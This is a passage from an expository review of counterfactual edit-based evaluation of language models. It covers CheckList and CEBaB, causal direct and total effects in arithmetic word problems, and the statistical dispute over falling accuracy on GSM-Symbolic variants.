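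The researchers tested sentiment analysis systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, mostly on tweets about airlines. In one directional test, they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet. Google's sentiment score became more positive by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's and 5.0% for Amazon's.

In an invariance test, Google's prediction changed in 20.8% of cases when the researchers replaced one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada". It also changed in 16.2% of cases when they replaced neutral words such as "the" or "that" with other neutral words. Most of the apparent effect of place names may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to wording, as in Yang and colleagues' test of medical questions, rather than an association between places and good or bad feelings.

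CheckList also includes simple items with known labels, which catch a system that gives every tweet the same score. All three commercial systems failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

### CEBaB

CheckList counts failures, whereas *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses edits to measure how much a property of a text affects a model's output. Crowd workers were asked to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall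 rating from one to five stars.

Write x(c) for a review in which the chosen aspect has value c, and x(c′) for the version in which it has value c′. The estimated effect on a model f for that review is

f(x(c′)) − f(x(c)),

and the average over n pairs estimates the causal effect of the aspect on the model:

(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ(c′)) − f(xᵢ(c))].

Comparing two versions of the same review keeps the effect of service out of the estimate for food. Comparing all reviews that praise the food with all those that criticise it would mix the two effects if restaurants with good food tend to have good service. The same calculation on the workers' star ratings gives the aspect's effect on people's judgements. Abraham and colleagues applied both to a BERT model that predicts star ratings.

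| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's prediction (stars) | Effect on workers' ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT gave the four aspects the same order of importance as the workers did, but it reacted about 45% more strongly to service.

CEBaB is mainly meant to test explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as food quality influenced a model's prediction. Abraham and colleagues compared these estimates with the measured effects. They also included a simple baseline, which finds an unedited review of another visit with the aspect values that the edited version should have. It then subtracts the model's prediction for the original review from its prediction for the review it found. The baseline was the best method overall, and only two of the published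 methods matched it on any measure of error. The comparison was not quite equal, because the baseline was given predicted labels for every aspect and the change to estimate, while several other methods had neither.

Researchers can also use this method to check the explanations that language models give for their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) removes or replaces a concept in a question to estimate the concept's effect on the answer, then compares that effect with the one the model's explanations imply.

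Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, question whether human edits are a good standard for judging explanations. An editor who changes one aspect of a review has to guess what else would have been different. Toker and colleagues avoid this by generating the texts from a causal model that they specify. Their model for job applications, for example, contains an applicant's gender, education and work experience, and gender affects the applicant's quality rating only through variables such as education. A program draws values for all the variables, and GPT-4o writes a personal statement from them, following a template and a fictional persona. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it and has GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same template and persona. Two other datasets cover descriptions of symptoms and interviews with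 nurses about the risk of violence at work.

Earlier researchers had found that on CEBaB, asking a language model to edit the review gave better explanations than searching for a similar real one, but the opposite was true on the new datasets. Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. Edits by a language model scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.74 for the best search method. They suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit text much as people do, and CEBaB used human edits as the standard. But the new test also put the editing model at a disadvantage, because it had to guess rules that the researchers had invented, while the search method used texts produced under those rules. The result therefore shows that a method can agree with human editors without recovering the process that produced a text, but not that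 edits by language models are poor in general.

### When an edit is a valid intervention

Even when the original and edited texts form a true counterfactual pair, causal inference still assumes that each change has only one version, or that all its versions have the same effect. In their survey, Feder and colleagues call this assumption consistency, which is unrelated to the consistency score for contrast sets. Their example is a website that studies how a female icon affects the number of likes a post gets. If red and blue icons have different effects and nobody recorded the colours, "the effect of the icon" is not well defined.

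There is nearly always more than one way to make the same edit to natural text. A reviewer could criticise a restaurant's food by calling the lobster "terrible" or by saying it was a little cold, and a model's output may differ between the two. CEBaB's estimates are therefore averages over the versions its workers happened to write. Many workers rewrote a large part of the review, so tone or length may have changed along with the chosen aspect.

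Large edits can also make a sensitivity test too easy. One IMDb contrast set replaces "fails miserably" and several other phrases with praise, so a model that only counts positive and negative words could get both versions right. But simple models can still struggle with edited reviews. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained classifiers that only look at which words occur in a review. Their accuracy was 10–37% lower on film and book reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment than on the originals. One classifier had learned to treat "free" as a negative word because it was common in bad reviews of e-books. If an editor only replaces "boring" with "interesting", "free" still pushes that classifier toward a negative label.

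Even a careful edit may have a disputed label. In CEBaB, the editors nearly always made the change they intended, since 99% of the edited aspects had a majority label that matched the editor's goal. The effect of the edits on the overall rating was less certain, because fewer than three of the five workers agreed on a star rating for 12% of the texts. Abraham and colleagues moved every group containing such a text into the training data. This keeps the test labels clear, but the measured effects therefore come from reviews that are easier to rate than average.

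NLI labels are less reliable. Madaan and colleagues used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each of about 1,500 MultiNLI items. The majority answer differed from the original label on 32% of them. These items seem to be harder than average, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. In one item, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. MultiNLI's label is "neutral", but 66 of the 100 people chose "entailment". Llama 3.1 405B also chose "entailment", which the benchmark counts as wrong.

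Label errors lower consistency more than accuracy. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model scores 95% on single items but only 77% on sets of five.

Automatic edits add another source of error because the program may not make the intended change. Wang and Culotta generated training examples by replacing influential words with their opposites and reversing the label, so that "dull" became "lively" or "colorful". They report that most of the resulting sentences were reasonable but give no error rate.

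Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check whether GPT-4o's texts expressed the values it had been given, either directly or by implication. The texts expressed 94.2% of the values on average, ranging from 84.7% in the job applications to 100% in the descriptions of symptoms. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o avoids stating sensitive facts such as race. The annotators also rated how well each pair of texts passed for the same person's writing under different circumstances. The average was 4.44 out of 5, with the job applications again lowest at 4.07. These figures are not directly comparable with CEBaB's 99%, which covers only the aspect that a worker set out to change.

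A missing value makes a model look less sensitive than it is, because the two versions of the text may then not differ in the property under test. This matters for Toker and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's predictions change little with race, gender and age, perhaps because of its safety training. When they changed the applicant's race, GPT-4o's predictions moved by 0.417 on their scale, while the effect built into the data was 0.636. Missing values probably don't explain the whole gap, since the predictions of a DeBERTa model trained on the generated applications moved by 0.715. But GPT-4o wasn't trained on these data, so its predictions need not match the built-in effect. In the interviews with nurses, changing race moved its predictions by 0.724, more than the built-in effect of 0.484, so its low sensitivity to race does not hold across tasks.

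## Measuring direct and total effects in arithmetic problems

An evaluator who edits an arithmetic word problem can calculate the new correct answer, whereas people have to judge how many stars an edited restaurant review deserves. The evaluator can also choose edits that leave the answer unchanged. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) used these two properties to separate a model's response to a change in the correct answer from its response to anything else in the problem. Jin's thesis reprints the study as its chapter on arithmetic.

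### A causal graph for word problems

Each problem consists of a template T, which is text with gaps for numbers, and the operands N that fill those gaps. In one problem, Mark has n₁ trees, plants n₂ more, and wants to know how many he will have. The template contains the operations O, here a single addition, and the irrelevant wording S, such as Mark and his trees. The operations and operands determine the correct result, G = f_O(N), so G is 25 when the operands are 12 and 13. R is the model's answer.

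In the causal graph, arrows run from T to O and S, and from O and N to G. For a model that solves the problem as intended, the only other arrow runs from G to R. G appears nowhere in the text, so this arrow stands for whatever calculation makes the answer follow the correct result. The graph also allows for unwanted arrows that bypass G. An arrow would run from N to R if a model did better with 100 than with other numbers because 100 is common in its training data, and from S to R if a story about candies made the model favour small numbers. Stolfo and colleagues offer the graph only as a reasonable standard for judging models, and don't claim to know how people solve such problems.

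Let P be the model's probability distribution over answers before an edit, P′ the distribution afterwards, and δ(P, P′) a measure of the difference between them. The total causal effect (TCE) and direct causal effect (DCE) of the operands are both averages of δ, but over different edits:

TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N);

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N | G).

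The second formula allows only operands that give the same result as the original ones. Changing Mark's 12 + 13 to 10 + 15 keeps G at 25, so if the model's answer changes, the effect cannot have come through G. Changing 12 + 13 to 12 + 20 raises G to 32, so the model's answer should change too. Four hypothetical models show how the effects combine when δ is 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise.

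| Model | 12 + 13 | 10 + 15 | 12 + 20 | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 25 | 25 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the second number | 13 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds, then adds one more | 26 | 26 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

The direct effect therefore tests invariance and should be low. The first formula allows random draws that leave the result unchanged, but Stolfo and colleagues measured the total effect using only operands that changed the result. The total effect thus tests sensitivity and should be high.

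The researchers also varied the wording. To measure the direct effect of S, they swapped in another story with the same operation and numbers. A problem about an order for 6 cases of 17 T-shirts became one about a roller coaster that costs 6 tickets for each of 17 friends, and the result stayed at 102. To measure the total effect of T, they swapped in a story that called for a different operation. In the first problem of one pair, Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, so Charles has 17. In the second, Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6, which makes 29.

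### Changed answers and changed confidence

Stolfo and colleagues used two versions of δ. One is the indicator in the table above, which compares the model's most probable answer before and after the edit. The other, the relative change in confidence, uses the probabilities that the model gives to the old correct result g and the new one g′:

δ = ½ [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

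Suppose that after the change to 12 + 20, the probability of 25 falls from 0.60 to 0.02 and the probability of 32 rises from 0.01 to 0.50. The two terms are 29 and 49, so δ is their average, 39. If an edit preserves the result, g and g′ are equal. The formula then reduces to (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 − 1, where ρ is the result's probability before the edit divided by its probability after. This is zero when the probability stays the same and positive otherwise. For example, if the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, δ is about 0.08.

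Either measure can show a change when the other shows little or none. If the probability of 25 drops from 0.90 to 0.30 but 25 is still the most probable answer, the first measure shows no change and the second gives 0.67. With a weak model, the top answer may change from one wrong number to another while the probability of the right one barely changes. Relative change also has no upper limit. A correct result that becomes 30 times more probable, from 0.001 to 0.03, adds a great deal to the average even if another number is still more probable.

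### Results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA

The templates came from three public collections of word problems, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP. Stolfo and colleagues kept the "How many" questions and turned each into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the model had to give the answer as its next token (a word or number in its vocabulary), without writing out any working. There were 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three, all using whole numbers up to 300. Most models were tested on 500 pairs of problems per template, but the larger and more expensive ones were tested on 20.

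The main study tested thirteen models, all now of historical interest: five sizes of GPT-2, four open models from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of GPT-3. The smallest GPT-2 models responded little to any edit. One of them, Distil-GPT-2, gave extra probability to round results such as 10, 20 and 30. Models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-Neo responded more, but they responded about equally to edits that preserved the result and edits that changed it.

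For EleutherAI's two largest models, the conclusion depended on the measure. In terms of relative confidence, the total effect of the operands was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J-6B and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX-20B, but the two effects were almost equal in terms of how often the answer changed. The probability of the correct result evidently moved in the right direction, but seldom far enough to determine the model's answer.

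GPT-3 Davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions, was much better on two-operand problems. Its answer changed in about 17% of pairs where the operands changed but the result did not. Stolfo and colleagues measured a gap of about 84 points between the total and direct effects, so its answer changed almost every time the result did. For the wording, the gap was 76 points. The Davinci models also had the highest direct effects when measured by relative confidence, probably because they kept the same answer while its probability varied. Their confidence figures are approximations because OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, which omitted the correct result in fewer than 10% of cases.

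Stolfo and colleagues then tested three sizes of LLaMA, along with Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The gap between the effects grew with size within the LLaMA family, but size alone did not explain it, because LLaMA 7B had a gap of 9.0 points and the much larger GPT-NeoX-20B had a gap of only 5.2. Alpaca's gap was 9.5 points. Its instruction training had lowered both effects, making it less responsive to irrelevant changes but also to changes that mattered. OpenAI had not published enough about Davinci's training to explain that model's results.

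### Why three operands were harder

When the researchers moved to three-operand problems, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87. This means that when two problems had the same correct answer, the model gave the same answer to both in only 13% of pairs. In the other 87%, it could have got at most one of the two right, so its accuracy on these problems was at most 56.5%.

Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as brittleness, but random errors could also produce it in a model that doesn't rely on particular numbers. Suppose a model makes mistakes at random, with accuracy a, and never makes the same mistake twice. Its two answers match only when both are right, so its direct effect is 1 − a². A fall in accuracy from 91% to 36% would raise the direct effect from 0.17 to 0.87. The measure cannot distinguish such a model from one that relies on a shortcut.

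Later work on other models suggests that calculation errors are a large part of the explanation. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested setting up a problem separately from calculating the answer. One item asks what Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The correct setup is 12 × (50/60), or x × (y/60) if the problem has letters in place of numbers. Without written steps, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer errors setting up problems than evaluating the finished expression. Letting four of the models write out their steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on pure calculation, but by only 6.7 points on setting up problems with letters. Even so, without written steps, Llama-3 8B set up only 45.7% of the problems with letters correctly, and the largest Qwen model 76.8%.

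*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines why three models with seven or eight billion parameters have difficulty adding several numbers in one step. A model writes a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column carries, and because the tens digits add up to 9, they carry only if the units do. The models behaved as though they looked only one column ahead and guessed when that column left the carry uncertain. With two operands, this happens for 1 of the column's 19 possible sums, compared with 4 of 28 for three operands and 9 of 37 for four. Baeumel and colleagues estimate from this that the first digit should be right 97.4% of the time with two operands, close to what they observed in Mistral and Gemma. The estimate treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but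 9 is the most common, and accounting for that would bring the estimate nearer to 95%. Their study also covers only addition, whereas the word problems used all four operations.

### Objections to the measures

The last model in the table above, which always adds one too many, has the ideal pair of effects but never gives a right answer, because a changed answer counts as sensitivity whether or not it is correct. For the same reason, a model that answered at random would have a total effect close to 1. Its direct effect would be equally high, so the gap between the two effects is more informative than either alone. Even the gap has to be read alongside accuracy. The confidence measure handles this better because it follows the probability of the correct result. Across templates, it correlated only modestly with accuracy, defined here as having the correct result among the ten most probable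 answers. The correlations were 0.24 for the total effect of the operands, 0.49 for the total effect of the template, and −0.26 and −0.36 for the two direct effects.

Changing the operands can also change how hard the calculation is. One of Stolfo and colleagues' pairs compares a school that has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each to a school that has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each. Both have 130 classrooms, but multiplying by 10 is easier. A direct effect may therefore reflect difficulty as well as familiarity with certain numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, controls for the size of the numbers in each problem for a similar reason.

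The researchers inferred the effect of the operations because they could not measure it separately. Turning Sean's subtraction into an addition requires changing some of the wording, and in practice they replaced the whole story. They compared the total effect of the template with the direct effect of the wording and attributed the difference to the operations. This is a reasonable indication, but rates of changed answers do not simply add up, because if a new story alone is enough to change an answer, the new operation cannot change it a second time.

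Cheng and colleagues came closer to changing the operation alone, by intervening inside Llama-3 8B. The model processes text in a series of layers, and the choice of operation seemed to emerge around the thirteenth and fourteenth. The researchers took the model's internal state from a problem that called for x − y and inserted it while the model was solving one that called for 5 + 3. The model then calculated 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5 + 3 = 8, although the problem's wording and numbers stayed the same. They did this only with simple problems of one or two steps.

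Stolfo and colleagues also assume that the models had not seen the problems in training, and acknowledge that this may be false. Because they filled the templates with new numbers, remembering an original answer would rarely have helped, but a model could still have chosen the operation by recognizing the story. As a check, they deleted the question from each problem, and the total and direct effects became about equal, so the models were not answering from the rest of the template alone.

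*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) avoids this problem by generating new items, and makes a much smaller change to the wording. If Alice has 5 apples and the problem asks how many Bob has, it can state that Bob has 3 fewer than Alice or that Alice has 3 more than Bob. The solution is 5 − 3 = 2 in both versions, but the word "more" in the second suggests addition. Almost all the models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, did significantly worse on the second type, as children do. Letting the models reason in writing made most such direct effects of wording stronger.

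The same researchers found that sums with a carry were no harder for the models than sums without one. This is compatible with the results of Baeumel and colleagues, whose models handled most carries well but had trouble when the next column added up to 9, even in sums with no carry, such as 256 + 142.

### Later uses of the method

*Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) brought the method back to natural language inference. Each item is a pair of sentences made by putting two related terms into the same sentence frame, so the correct label depends only on the frame and on how the terms are related. For example, "There are no students yet" entails "There are no first-year students yet". Replacing the terms with "people" and "women" preserves the entailment, so a changed prediction indicates a direct effect. To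 measure the total effect, the replacement terms also change the correct label. If a cat is on a PC, it is on a machine, but replacing these terms with "tree" and "fruit tree" removes the entailment.

| Model | Direct effect of the terms | Total effect of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| The same, with further training | 0.332 | 0.361 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 0.343 | 0.613 |
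| The same, with further training | 0.276 | 0.754 |

The further training used HELP, another entailment dataset. BERT changed its prediction about as often when it shouldn't have as when it should have. RoBERTa was no steadier than BERT before the further training, but it was much more responsive to changes that should have altered its prediction. An invariance test alone would not have shown this difference.

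The 2023 version of this work defined the total effect as the average prediction after the edit minus the average before it. With two labels coded 0 and 1, changes in opposite directions cancel, so a perfect model could score zero. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) defines it as the share of predictions that change, as in Stolfo and colleagues' first measure.

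The closest application to newer models is *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It starts from questions that a model has answered correctly, such as "What is 50 times 20?", and makes two altered versions of each. One hides the 50, which makes the question unanswerable, and the other hides the word "is", which leaves it answerable. The main measure is the share of answers that change in the first case minus the share that change in the second. The paper calls this an approximate direct effect. It is the direct effect of the question's meaning, so a high value is good, whereas the direct effect that Stolfo and colleagues measure is unwanted.

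*Beyond Surface Structure* tests twelve models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3, on five tasks that include two-digit multiplication and GSM8K. The measure was positive for most models and rose with accuracy. The GPT and Claude models depended mainly on meaning, while the open models were more sensitive to surface changes, though larger ones were less so. An advantage of starting from correct answers is that any change after harmless damage is an error. But when the 50 is missing, every response other than 1,000 counts in the model's favour, including nonsense. A related study, *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), tests GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic using probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, the quantities that Joshi and colleagues applied to words.

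No one appears to have published a repeat of Stolfo and colleagues' exact measurements on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need a different design for models that write out their reasoning, because their first token after the problem would usually begin the working rather than give the answer. Researchers could still compare final answers, but they would have to redefine the confidence measure.

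## Rewritten questions and the dispute over falling accuracy

Most researchers who rewrite mathematics problems compare a model's accuracy on the original and rewritten questions, rather than measuring direct and total effects as Stolfo and colleagues did. They often take a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model relied on familiar wording or numbers. The best-known study of this type concluded in 2025 that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Two re-examinations in 2026 dispute that conclusion, one because of the study's statistics and numbers, the other because of the irrelevant clauses in its questions.

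### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube (14). The template has gaps for the name, the relative and the numbers. It sets a range for each number and requires the toys to add up to the total. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and having it write out its steps before answering.

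Changing the numbers in a question changes the correct answer, so this is a sensitivity test. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer. In a question about the cost of a phone call, for example, they added a second price cut and a discount.

Another version tests invariance by adding a clause that should not change the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

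| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

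Numbers mattered more than names. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 88.6% when only the names were new and 83.1% when only the numbers were.

Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching questions and solution steps to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning formally. They pointed out that scores varied between the 50 sets although the required steps were the same, that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, and that models turned irrelevant statements into operations. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, often did not help. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved only from 18.6% to 19.6%, but Mistral 7B, a weaker model, improved from 16.2% to 62.5%, perhaps because it copied the steps in the examples.

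Several of these observations are equally consistent with a model that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes. The new versions have new answers, so a model that gets 79% of them right must be calculating them somehow. Harder questions lower the accuracy of any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. Random mistakes could also explain the variation between sets. At 79.1% accuracy, they would produce a standard deviation of up to 4.1 points between sets of 100 questions, and Gemma's was 3.0.

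### Repeated measurements of the same question

To check whether the falls could be due to chance, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test to compare each model's 50 scores on the variants with its score on the original questions. The test treats the original score as exact, although the model answered each original question only once. Gemma 2 9B Instruct averaged 7.9 points lower on the variants, a fall of about 19 times the standard error of that average. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so it is fairer to compare the fall with the standard deviation of scores on single sets. The fall is only 2.6 times that standard deviation. The t-test also gave p < 0.001 for o1-mini, which scored 1.5 points higher on the variants, a gain of less than one standard deviation.

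The 5,000 variants also contain less information than 5,000 separate questions would. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80%. With 5,000 independent questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points. If the model got all versions of each question right or all of them wrong, there would in effect be only 100 observations, and the standard error would be 4 points. Real models fall between these extremes. Gemma 2 27B Instruct, for example, got all versions right or all versions wrong for 56% of the questions.

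*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* takes account of this in its re-evaluation of 20 of the models, all open ones with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. It fits a mixed-effects logistic regression to each model's answers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + u_q + β₁V.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u_q is how much easier or harder question q is than average for that model. Because every question has its own u_q, the regression compares variants with the original they came from. The exponential of β₁ is an odds ratio, and a value below 1 means the model does worse on variants. With an odds ratio of 0.23, a model that answers an original question correctly 75% of the time would answer a variant of it correctly about 41% of the time.

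To estimate the uncertainty in β₁, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each question with all its versions, then refitted the regression. They did this 2,000 times. If nearly all the refits give a negative β₁, the fall in accuracy probably does not depend on which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

Accuracy fell significantly at the 5% level for eight of the 20 models. In the table, p-values are in brackets, and the last column comes from a second regression that also controls for the size of the numbers in the question.

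| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
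| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if no model had changed. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's fall remained significant.

The results don't show that the other models were robust, because a regression on only 100 questions can easily miss a moderate fall. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, about as much as several models in the table, but its p-value was 0.078. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same questions. If the variants happened to be harder than the originals, every model's score would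 tend to fall.

Some of the published scores may also be wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same results for Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, 87.0% on the original questions and 79.1% on the variants. In the re-evaluation, the base model scored 69.0% on the originals and the instruction-tuned version scored 86.0%. The published table also shows Gemma 7B falling 24.4 points, with a variant score identical to that of its instruction-tuned version. In the re-evaluation, it fell 0.3 points.

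### Larger numbers

The variants appear to use larger numbers, which would make them harder in one respect. In the published template for Sophie's toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, compared with 62 and 14 in the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues had widened some ranges to get enough valid versions, but judged that the numbers had not grown significantly. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports that they had, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.12. This means that the share of numbers below some cut-off is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

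The second regression measures the size of a question's numbers by adding their base-10 logarithms, so each extra digit adds roughly one unit. Sophie's question scores 5.1. A variant in which Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys scores 7.4. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, each unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.77, so this difference would multiply the odds by about 0.56. On this variant, the model got 158 instead of 148 when adding the first three numbers, subtracted the total from that sum instead of the sum from the total, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

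After controlling for number size, four of the eight falls in accuracy were no longer statistically significant. But an effect can lose significance without disappearing. Gemma 2B's odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, while Phi-3.5 Mini's moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers explain much more of Phi-3.5 Mini's fall than of Gemma 2B's.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had defended their results by checking the equations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about two points, too little to explain the whole fall they reported. The regression for the base version of this model is consistent with this, since its accuracy did not depend on number size.

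A more direct test is to let a computer do the arithmetic. With worked solutions, Phi-2's accuracy had fallen by 20 points on the variants, by far the largest fall among the 20 models. When the models wrote short Python programs instead, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently set up the new problems as well as the old ones, but had made more mistakes in calculating the answers.

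Results also depended on the format of the worked examples. Rewriting their solutions in slightly different English removed the significant fall in accuracy for six of the eight models. But it also reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the original questions from 55% to 21%, with many empty answers, so a smaller gap did not make that model more reliable. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models reproduced patterns from their training data. They inferred this by elimination and had no direct evidence of what the models had memorised.

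### Auditing the irrelevant clauses

The re-evaluation did not cover the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest falls. The clause about small kiwis clearly doesn't change the answer, but some others are less clear. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, but adds that the buyers will donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The reference answer is $60, which counts all the items. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. A reader who assumes that the donation was mentioned for a reason might do the same.

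In March 2026, another team repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

Only 117 clauses, or 12.4%, qualified as truly irrelevant. One mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a question about buying fewer. One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change his total.

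The size of the drop in accuracy evidently depends a great deal on which clauses are used. With the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 approved clauses, it fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. This was true even of the GPT-4o version that was current when the original study appeared, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the smaller drops.

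The replication has weaknesses too. Its clauses may differ from the unreleased ones, even though they produced similar falls. The approved set has only 117 questions, so the standard error at 95% accuracy is about two points. The result therefore rules out a fall of 30 points but not one of three or four.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and approved 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors did not agree well, with a Cohen's κ of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The falls in accuracy remained indistinguishable from zero on the clauses that either auditor approved, so the result does not depend on the stricter auditor.

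A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. If they tend to treat irrelevant details as relevant, they will reject exactly the clauses that would mislead the model under test, which would hide the errors the test is meant to find. People who had not seen the models' answers could settle this by judging the clauses, ideally by solving the questions with and without them.

### Rewording that keeps the numbers

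Rewritten questions can avoid the problem of larger numbers by keeping the original ones. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) collected 130 competition-level school problems, half from the MATH benchmark and half from other past competitions. Two language models rewrote each problem twice, changing the names, the setting and the letters for the unknowns but not the numbers or the answer. The researchers checked the rewritten problems by hand.

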